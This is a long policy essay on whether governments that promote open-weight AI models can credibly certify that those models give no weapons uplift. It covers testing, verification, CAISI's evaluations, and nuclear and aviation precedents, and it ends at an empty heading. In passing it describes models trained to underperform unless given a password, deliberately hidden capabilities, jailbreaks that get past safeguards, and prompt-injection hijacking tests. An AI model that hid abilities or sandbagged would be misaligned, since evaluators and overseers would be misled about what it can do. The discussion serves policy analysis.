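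For these reasons, a test of refusals can't support a claim that an open-weight model meets a capability limit. Norland's testers would have to measure what the model can do after a skilled team has altered it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The same arithmetic applies to each altered version, but nobody can list all the versions an attacker might make.

### Secret questions, secret data and later improvements

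Good test questions partly reveal the hardest steps in making a weapon, so a government would not want to publish them or give them to a rival. A developer who obtained them could also train its model to do badly on those questions alone. But if Norland keeps its questions secret, its neighbours cannot check the score it reports.

With open weights, each government can test a model with its own questions and compare only the results. This works well until the results differ. If Norland reports a score below the limit and a neighbour reports one above it, neither can show that its test was better without revealing the questions. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, inspected by both sides, that can run computations without exposing the inputs. The proposal has broader purposes, but the two governments could use such a data centre to settle their dispute once they had built it.

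Norland might want to support its certificate by saying that Fjellmark filtered dangerous virology out of the training data, but outsiders can't tell from the published weights what the data contained. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't document how much data they filtered. They also describe cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove it had trained a model in a particular way without revealing its secrets. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could eventually verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but they might not be able to verify a rule about all of it. The dangerous documents would all fit easily into the other 10%, so even a strong check on training might miss them.

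Testers who don't know a model's training data may also fail to look for an unusual ability, and a developer could hide one deliberately. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They found that fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. Foreign testers can do this with an open-weight model because they have the weights, but only if they suspect the ability is there and have good examples to train on.

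Improvements made after release are the most serious obstacle, because no amount of care beforehand can rule them out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how people get more out of a finished model, without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer, generating many answers to the same question, or connecting it to tools and a memory. People can also change the weights by fine-tuning, and new data for this may appear years later. Norland can therefore prove at most that its testers did not get the model past the limit with the methods available on a certain date.

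Another government can disprove the claim by getting the model past the limit. Publishing the demonstration would be unwise because it would teach others how to repeat it, so the government would have to show Norland's officials in private. If Norland then denied the result, third countries might not know whom to believe, although they could download the same weights and investigate.

### Comparing each release with the last

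To certify that a model adds no marginal uplift, Norland has to compare the help the new model gives with the help people could already get. Open weights make this comparison easier to repeat, because an archived copy of a published model never changes and any government can test it years later. A developer can update or withdraw a closed model, or refuse to let foreign testers use it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with what was already available.

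Even accurate comparisons can mislead if each developer compares its model only with the latest ones. Suppose that 20 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory task with the best models available, and that each new release raises the success rate by 3% of its previous level. The first release raises the rate only to 20.6 in 100, but after ten releases it is 20 × 1.03^10, or about 26.9, an increase of 34%. After 24 releases it has doubled. If companies in five or six countries made those releases, each government could say, with some justification, that its own company's model changed almost nothing.

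*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. States could instead agree on a fixed baseline, such as the models available on the day of the agreement. If they allowed an increase of up to 10% above it, the fourth release in the example would fail. However, a fixed baseline eventually blocks releases that make no difference. If foreign companies have already published models 30% above the baseline, Norland protects nobody by stopping Fjellmark from matching them. Comparing Fjellmark's release with existing models is therefore reasonable, but a government cannot use that comparison to tell whether the overall danger is growing. Norland could report both comparisons, and its neighbours should pay more attention to the fixed one.

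Small differences are also very hard to measure in people. Researchers would need roughly 70,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 20.6% at the usual standard of statistical significance. The mid-2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. A certificate of no marginal uplift would therefore mean only that Norland had not detected any. A small, careless study is more likely to miss an effect than a large, careful one, so other governments would need to know the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. Benchmarks are much cheaper and can detect smaller differences, but they do not measure uplift directly.

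### Searching the copies

A certificate of outcome concerns what users do with models, which Norland can't see. At best, it can examine the derivatives that people have posted online. Suppose there are 100,000 derivatives of Fjellmark's model, and inspectors check 1,000 of them at random with a test that recognises every dangerous model. If only one derivative is dangerous, they have a 1% chance of finding it. If 100 are dangerous, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so the inspectors would miss all 100 more than a third of the time.

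A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. By the same reasoning as for the 300 prompts, if inspectors found nothing dangerous among 1,000 derivatives, the whole collection could still contain up to about 300 dangerous ones, at 95% confidence. If it contained only one, they would have to examine 95,000 derivatives to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Real inspectors would do worse because their tests would miss some dangerous models. If a test recognised only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 would fall from 63% to about 39%. A thorough test involves altering each model to see what it can do, and Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models efficiently as an unsolved problem. Sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that break the sites' rules.

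Inspectors could improve their chances by starting with derivatives whose descriptions mention biology or the removal of refusals. Casper and colleagues also describe methods for tracing a derivative's ancestry from its weights, and watermarks that a developer can build into a model. Once somebody had found a dangerous derivative, Norland could use these tools to show whether it came from Fjellmark's model. But inspectors searching this way can find only models that people have posted, and a group that wants a weapon has no reason to post its own.

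Even a perfect search would show only what the derivatives can do. To learn what people do with them, inspectors would need records of use. The developer of a closed model could in principle let inspectors search its logs for signs of weapons work, as Anthropic's staff did. Companies and users would object, because the logs contain private conversations and commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between states, in which the openness needed to prove compliance also exposes information that a government wants to protect. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from private copies, so it could not offer inspectors such a search.

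Publishing a model's weights therefore makes it easier for other governments to check what the model can do, but almost impossible for them to check how people use it. This is a problem for a state that promotes open weights, because its neighbours care about capability mainly as a clue to how people use the model. Years without a known case would be only weak evidence in Norland's favour, because few people try to make such weapons and those who get help from a model may leave no trace. A careful government would not sign the certificate, since it could never prove the claim and a single confirmed case would disprove it.

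### What research on AI agreements offers

Most research on verifying AI agreements is instead about how to check what states do with large numbers of chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements that rely on controlling hardware. They divide the work into three tasks: ensuring that monitored data centres follow the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that a state has hidden. They conclude that as violations require less computing, finding hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable.

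Published weights can run on far less hardware than satellites can reliably detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four newer chips. Even if each does the work of several H100s, the installation is hundreds of times too small for satellites to find reliably. Many smaller open-weight models run on consumer chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

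*Verifying International Agreements on AI* has a similar limit. It covers only the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months, and accepts that methods based on random samples and approximate measurements may not distinguish a small violation from noise. The limit is partly deliberate, because checking small users would mean intruding on private computers. Two of the methods it examines (security features built into chips, and devices that read the traffic between chips) might reveal even small uses of a leading model, but only if the weights stayed encrypted and never ran on chips without such controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly suggests keeping weights inside a secure data centre and watching it closely, an option that a state gives up when it encourages developers to publish their weights.

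Hosted services are easier to supervise than private copies, but supervision still depends on the host's cooperation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models after training. The technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari judged none adequate against a capable state that ran the service itself and wanted to deceive. The ratings concern large commercial providers and do not cover people who run open-weight models locally.

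The research is more useful for the period before release. Suppose Norland's neighbours suspect that Fjellmark has trained a second, stronger model and hidden it from the laboratory. Checks on large data centres could show whether the company's declared training runs account for the computing it used. If they do, that would support the claim that Norland had tested every covered model. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They think sharing knowledge about AI risks is already feasible, provided that the state sharing it accepts the risk of misuse. An agreement to exchange test results would be of this kind.

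Methods that depend on new chips may take more than five years. Ansari's hardware study found that the mechanisms treaties need most, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips. Developers will publish many more models in that time.

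Gomes wants to use similar hardware to make openness safer, instead of restricting publication. Chips would provide proof of what they were running and could limit the computing power available to unapproved software. This is one of the few proposals that could apply to copies of a model after release. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use lack these controls, and that hardware that transmits information about its owner's activity threatens civil liberties. A group that wanted to avoid the controls could buy older chips, so for many years the system would mostly monitor people who had no reason to evade it.

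Harack and colleagues observe that verification is easier when an activity needs something that exists in a known, limited quantity. If inspectors can account for nearly all of a country's chips, few remain for a secret project. Nuclear inspectors use the same reasoning when they compare a plant's uranium records with what they find there. But a published model can be copied without limit, so inspectors could account for a million copies of Fjellmark's model and still not know how many others exist.

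## Can a government be believed when it certifies the firms it promotes?

A government that certifies models from companies it promotes has a conflict of interest. Suppose Norland's laboratory finds that Fjellmark's new model can get beginners past a hard step in making a pathogen. If Norland announces this, customers may switch to a foreign model, officials who praised the company will be embarrassed, and countries planning to build their public services on Norland's technology may choose a rival's. Norland can avoid all of this by saying nothing, and perhaps nobody will ever find out.

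American politicians already discuss open-weight models in terms of market share and strategic advantage. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compared Chinese models to the cheap network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying for years after Congress first heard warnings about it. Their recommendations begin with a section called "Build the American Alternative". A government that had promoted American models would be reluctant to announce that they were dangerous.

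Officials can also mislead other governments without lying. Suppose a model that exceeds an agreed limit has a 40% chance of passing any one test, because testers differ in skill and luck. If Norland's laboratory runs three independent tests and reports only the best result, it can report a pass 78% of the time.

### How much a certificate should change minds

Other governments can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, to work out how far a certificate should reassure them. If C means that a state complies with its promise and S means that it has signed a certificate, then:

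P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose Norland's neighbours think there is a 50% chance that it complies. They expect a compliant state to certify 95% of the time, and a non-compliant state with a national champion to protect to certify 80% of the time. If there were 100 states of each kind, they would issue 175 certificates, and 95 of those, or 54%, would come from compliant states. Norland's certificate should therefore raise its neighbours' confidence by only four percentage points. If non-compliant states certified 10% of the time, 95 of 105 certificates would come from compliant states, and Norland's certificate should raise confidence to 90%.

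Compliant states behave the same way in both cases, so the value of the certificate depends on how often a state that is breaking its promise would sign anyway. When most such states would sign, a refusal is more informative than a signature. In the first case, 5 compliant states and 20 non-compliant ones would refuse, so a refusal should lower the neighbours' confidence that the state is compliant from 50% to 20%.

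Five annual certificates would raise confidence to 70% if each were independent evidence, but they would raise it less than that because the same ministry would sign all five for the same reasons.

How often states sign false certificates depends partly on how likely they are to be caught. If Norland would lose ten times as much from exposure as it gains from a false certificate, it benefits on average from signing whenever the chance of exposure is below one in ten. Exposure is more likely for a false claim about a published model's abilities, which other governments can test, than for one about what Norland's officials or Fjellmark's users have done.

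### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The evaluations of Chinese models that CAISI has published under the Action Plan are the closest real equivalent to such a certificate. The conflict of interest is reversed here, because the United States gains when a Chinese model does badly.

| Chinese model | Published | American models used for comparison | What CAISI tested | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
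| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss | Capability, cost, security, political bias, adoption | With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss | Capability, political bias, adoption | The best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones |
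| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, all closed | Capability and cost | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Capability, security, safeguards | As capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI | July 2026 | Leading closed models | Cyberattacks only | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

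In 2025, CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

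CAISI's methods were more careful than Lutnick's language. For V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did worst. Two of the nine benchmarks used non-public questions, which are harder for a developer to train for. The staff also reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that they were running the model properly. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on DeepSeek's figures, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

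Some of the results favoured the Chinese models. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight capability tests CAISI reported. GLM-5.2 resisted every public "hijacking" attack, in which someone hides malicious instructions in an email or document that the model reads. Other governments have good reason to believe these findings, because an agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would probably have left them out.

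None of the five evaluations appears to measure how much a model would help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Four measured cyberattack skill alongside other abilities, and the joint study of Kimi K3 measured only cyberattack skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was the only one to include sensitive biological questions, and it recorded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions could therefore look as dangerous as one that gave a working method. CAISI also didn't test a version of the model with its refusals removed, although it acknowledged that users could remove them.

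CAISI may have done more weapons tests than it published, since detailed results could help an attacker. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives DeepSeek's R1 a score of 38.6% on a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6%, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu. This test is closer to a measure of weapons assistance than anything in CAISI's table, but it only measures how well a model answers questions.

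American open-weight models have not received the same published scrutiny. CAISI used gpt-oss for comparison in its first two evaluations, but in 2026 it used closed models instead. It does not seem to have published a study devoted to any American open-weight model, including those from Meta and Nvidia.

This omission makes the safeguard results hard to interpret. CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models with their companies' filters switched on, as the public uses them, and GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone would run it on a private machine. That comparison is fair for a customer choosing between these models, but it measures the difference between closed and open-weight models as well as between American and Chinese ones. To separate the two effects, CAISI would have needed to ask gpt-oss or Nvidia's Nemotron the same biological questions.

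The agency has published unflattering results about an American company before. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart released evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both evaluations covered biology, and in the Sonnet tests, publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both models were closed, and their developers had agreed to the tests.

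### Criticism, support and political control

Critics have questioned CAISI's motives and conclusions. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the centre probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an independent index by the company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly steady. A Chinese editor's preface to the think-tank report on Huxiu goes further, calling such American warnings arguments for suppressing China. Supporters thought the DeepSeek study confirmed long-standing concerns. One quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) said Chinese models were "easier to subvert".

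Other people's measurements support much of what CAISI found about capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyberattack skills to be about four months behind the American frontier, the same as UK AISI's lower estimate. It put V4 Pro's overall ability eight months behind. That is longer than Epoch AI's usual four months for open-weight models, but *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a gap of up to nine months. These differences are about what one would expect from different models and tests.

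The political findings need more qualification. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Communist Party narratives as American models did. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to models for the testing company Vals AI and got more mixed results. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when asked whether China violated human rights. In CAISI's own tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

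The joint study of Kimi K3 was less open to suspicion, because two governments would have had to agree to distort it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also used a public benchmark that Moonshot could run itself. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, although CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at about 21% earlier that month. A Chinese official might still discount the result because Britain is a close American ally, but could not easily dismiss a test that Chinese engineers were able to repeat.

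CAISI's independence came under pressure during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director told the centre to stop publishing assessments while they carried out Trump's new order on model testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 studies still appeared in July. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

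Critics of the new arrangement worried that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Supporters thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press figures. The centre has not gone silent altogether. In October it helped write guidance on runaway AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but other governments can't use that guidance to learn what a particular model can do. If the White House can stop an assessment from being published, they can't assume that an American model is safe just because no problems have been reported.

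### Evaluations from China

Government-backed Chinese institutions have also tested models from both countries. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of Chinese and American models, open and closed, that covered biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The researchers sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, with red for intolerable risk, and put no model in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, they could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and they said firmer conclusions would need more detailed work.

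This study covers more about weapons than CAISI's published evaluations, and it is less partisan than Lutnick's announcement because it gives similar warnings about both countries' models. But it is a research report and does not commit the Chinese government to anything. The laboratory also set its own thresholds, and in doing so had the same conflict of interest as CAISI. Its finding that most models could be in the yellow zone is more persuasive than its finding that none was in the red, because the first was unwelcome news for Chinese developers and the second was convenient for them.

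### Promotion and inspection at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same two aims. Article IV recognises the parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article III requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of records and inspections.

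Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors check the declaration. A plant that begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30 should have 110 left. If the inspectors find only 102, the state has to explain the missing 8 kilograms, roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

Such checks have caught a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The chemistry of inspectors' samples showed that it had done so more than once, and the IAEA took the matter to the Security Council the next year. But before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, even though part of it was at the same site where they confirmed the material Iraq had declared. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept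 it give inspectors more information and access to more places.

A promise of peaceful use was much less effective by itself. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the treaty, and no inspector had the right to track the plutonium.

The IAEA's findings are fairly credible even though it promotes nuclear energy, because it has no particular stake in the reputation of any one country's reactors. Its inspectors also measure nuclear material, which a state cannot create or destroy by editing a record. Neither is true when Norland's ministry certifies Fjellmark's model.

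The accounting cannot work for published models, because inspectors have no fixed total of copies to check. The precedent is also weak for the United States, China and France, which, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, have no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept IAEA inspections. They open only selected civilian sites to the agency, under voluntary agreements.

### Dividing the Atomic Energy Commission

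A 1954 law told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to license its reactors. In the mid-1960s, experts working for the commission found that a severe reactor accident could do far more damage than the commission had estimated. The commission did not publish their work, and the public did not see it until 1973.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Because the new regulator had no duty to promote reactors, it had less to lose from a bad safety report.

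After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that the promotional outlook from before the division still influenced the regulator. A president can also weaken the separation. In May 2025 Trump ordered the regulator to speed up licensing and reconsider its safety rules, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to help American business, so a similar separation of certification from promotion would remove one obvious conflict. It would do less to reassure Beijing, because the regulator would still be American. The EU goes further with Mistral, whose supervisor is outside the French government.

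A nuclear regulator also keeps its power over a reactor after licensing it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. An equally independent AI regulator could discover a danger in a published model and have no way to shut the model down.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a closer parallel to one state relying on another's certificates. Under agreements with the United States, foreign regulators largely relied on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of American aircraft and checked only parts of the work themselves. In 1996 Congress removed the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation, but the FAA still let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification on its behalf.

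The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX with a new control system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, and the FAA staff responsible for certification did not fully understand the change. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA's analysts then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the number of deaths to 346.

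China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after that. The FAA publicly defended the aircraft's safety before grounding it on 13 March. European regulators then refused to let the FAA approve Boeing's changes on their behalf. They reviewed the design and flew the aircraft themselves, and let it return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

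The FAA's certificates had been credible because its record was good and because an unsafe airliner would eventually crash in public. They lost credibility when other regulators learned how much the FAA had relied on the manufacturer. Those regulators had interests too, since Europe has Airbus and China was developing a competing airliner, but nobody could dismiss the evidence of two crashes as commercial rivalry. AI certificates could have the same weakness as the FAA's. If Norland's laboratory only checked Fjellmark's own test report, its signature would add little to the company's word.

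The two cases differ in what regulators can do once a certificate turns out to be wrong. Airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft, and regulators knew where each one was and grounded the whole fleet within days. No regulator can find and withdraw every copy of a downloaded model. If a model helped someone make a weapon, there might also be no evidence that it did, so a false certificate could go undetected for years. Foreign testers do have one advantage, because they can download the model, while the European regulators depended on Boeing for the design data.

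### A state's own exposure

A defender of government certificates could reply that a state has strong reasons to be strict, because its own people would be among the victims. People in Norland would be at risk from an engineered pathogen even if a Norland model had helped make it. Officials might also fear a domestic terrorist more than a drop in Fjellmark's sales.

Governments do appear to act on such fears. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the American government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In China, as GLM-5.2 neared the performance of the leading models, policy analysts told Shen (*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026) that tighter regulation might be coming. The American examples involved closed models, though, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decisions.

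A state's own exposure to harm also gives it less reason for caution than the world as a whole has. Suppose that publishing a model would bring its home country benefits worth 10 units and cause expected harm worth 100 units, spread evenly over the world's population. The United States has about 4% of that population and France less than 1%, so either would gain overall from publishing, while China, with about 17%, would lose. Real harm would not fall so evenly, and governments may care about foreigners, but a government that counted only its own country's losses would accept too much risk.

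A state that fears for its own people has a reason to find out what a model can do, but not necessarily to tell its neighbours. If Norland's neighbours knew that it was frightened of its own models, they might put the chance that it complies at 80% instead of 50%. If non-compliant states still certify 80% of the time, Norland's certification would raise that estimate only to 83%.

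## What would let a state promote open weights and keep its promise?

A state that promotes open-weight models could make its promise about weapons more believable through several policies, which it could combine. The table compares five by what each would prevent, what each would let the state certify, and who would lose out.

| Policy | What it prevents | What the state could certify | Who loses |
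|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release, with weights public only below a capability limit | Publication of the most dangerous models | Testing and a capability limit | Developers of the strongest open models, and users who need private copies |
| Compulsory independent testing before release | Unchecked releases, and dangerous ones if the regulator can refuse them | Testing, and a capability limit if the regulator can refuse | Small developers, and any developer whose harmless model fails by mistake |
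| Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled, tested releases | Untested releases by companies that join | Testing, for those companies only | Closed developers, who give up some exclusivity |
| Testing by rival states that recognise each other's results | Releases that a government approves out of favouritism | Testing and a capability limit, with foreign confirmation | Governments, which lose some control over secrets and timing |
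| Controls outside the model, such as DNA screening | Some attempts to get materials, whichever model a person used | Its laws and its checks on suppliers | Suppliers and researchers |

### Publishing weights only below a limit

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers decide how openly to release a model based on evidence of its safety. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment for running experiments without getting the weights. The scheme draws on dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give vetted scientists access to genetic and health data.

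Restricted downloads are risky because small risks at each laboratory add up, and a single leak makes the model public for good. If 200 laboratories held copies and each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of its copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. A sandbox avoids most of this risk by keeping the weights in one place, but the model is then much like a closed one. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

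DeepSeek adopted its own form of tiered release in December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If it may publish a model's weights, it tests the model without the filters used on its hosted service. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in a risk area can be released. One that equals or beats the best open-weight model needs more analysis and approval. Inc. Russia, a business site, says the approval comes from an internal ethics committee. If a model matches the leading closed models in a dangerous area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines.

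This policy is better suited to preventing weapons assistance than China's draft export thresholds, which a small model with unusual skill in virology could escape. But its tiers depend on what other companies have released. If Moonshot published a model that was dangerously good at virology, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would drop into the lowest tier. To certify a capability limit, a state would need a limit that stayed fixed even when a competitor's model exceeded it, and someone other than the developer to apply it.

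If DeepSeek withheld the weights of its strongest models, some of the burden would fall on customers that keep confidential data on their own machines. Inc. Russia points out that they would have to use DeepSeek's cloud service for those models or switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Because switching is easy, one company can do little to prevent misuse by itself.

### Compulsory testing before release

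A government could take the decision to publish model weights away from developers. Harvard's Belfer Center recommended in August 2026 that the United States regulate AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set levels of computing and biological capability, with mandatory testing before deployment and incident reporting. If the regulator could also refuse permission to publish, tiered release would become law. Without that power, the state could certify that it had tested a model but might be unable to stop the developer from publishing it.

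Even a good test would fail some safe models and pass some dangerous ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 5% of safe ones. On average it would fail 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones a year, so nearly three-quarters of the models it failed would be safe. Their developers would need a quick way to appeal. The test would also pass one dangerous model every five years or so, and the regulator could not recall it after release.

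American law makes it harder to give the government the power to refuse a release. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include the constitutional protections for speech anyway. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to justify a ban in court. A similar rule for models would put the burden of proof on the government, which might have to show a judge secret test results within weeks.

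Export law is another possible basis for a refusal. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, because companies that coordinate may raise prices or shut out rivals. The leading American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including the distillation of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes granting the safe harbour on the condition that companies using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent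 risk evaluation.

The aim is mainly to win users from Chinese developers. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. American companies publish open models irregularly, so software developers can't plan around them. They also attach more conditions. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases had one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not cede the field to China.

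To succeed, a model would have to be good enough to beat its Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the company's valuable methods. The Manhattan Institute thinks there is a range of models that meets all three conditions, "even if it is narrow". That range could disappear for a particular skill. If Chinese developers published models above the safe limit in virology, no American model could be both better at virology and safe. But a model could still compete on programming or price while knowing little about dangerous viruses, and most customers would not notice the difference.

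The exchange is a limited way to prevent AI help with weapons. It would add an outside test for companies that joined, but Meta or Nvidia could decline the safe harbour and publish as before. It would also increase the number of strong open models. Hospitals and start-ups might switch to a safer American model, but someone who wanted help with a weapon could still download whichever model was most useful. If a company lost its legal protection for missing a release date because its model failed the test, it would press the evaluator to pass the model. A failed test would therefore have to count as a valid reason for missing the date.

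### Letting a rival test the model

Suppose Norland and a rival state, Estria, agree to test each other's strongest open-weight models before release. Estria's officials have reasons to look for faults in Fjellmark's model that Norland's officials have reasons to overlook. If both states' laboratories pass the model, other countries can trust the result more than either government's word alone.

Requiring a model to pass tests at two laboratories would catch more dangerous models but also block more safe ones. If the laboratories err independently and each misses 30% of dangerous models, both will miss only 9%. But if each wrongly fails 10% of safe models, 19% of safe models will fail at least one test. Laboratories that use the same methods will also tend to miss the same dangers, so the benefit would be smaller. Norland and Estria would need a third laboratory to settle disagreements, particularly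 if Estria failed every model that threatened its companies' sales.

A company would normally refuse to show its unreleased weights to a rival state. Fjellmark has less to lose than the developer of a closed model, because it plans to publish the weights within weeks. But if the model failed their tests, Estria's testers would have had access to a dangerous model that would never be published, and Estria might want to keep it. The testers would therefore have to work in Norland, on computers from which they could not copy the weights.

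Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's results without repeating every test. This saves companies time, but the Boeing case showed how quickly regulators stop relying on each other when a certificate turns out to be wrong. Estria could protect itself by repeating a random sample of Norland's tests. The states would also have to agree on common methods, which Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop together. They acknowledge that the institutes' priorities differ, with Britain's focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's more on particular applications. Countries without a testing body would still have to trust someone else's results.

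### Controls outside the model

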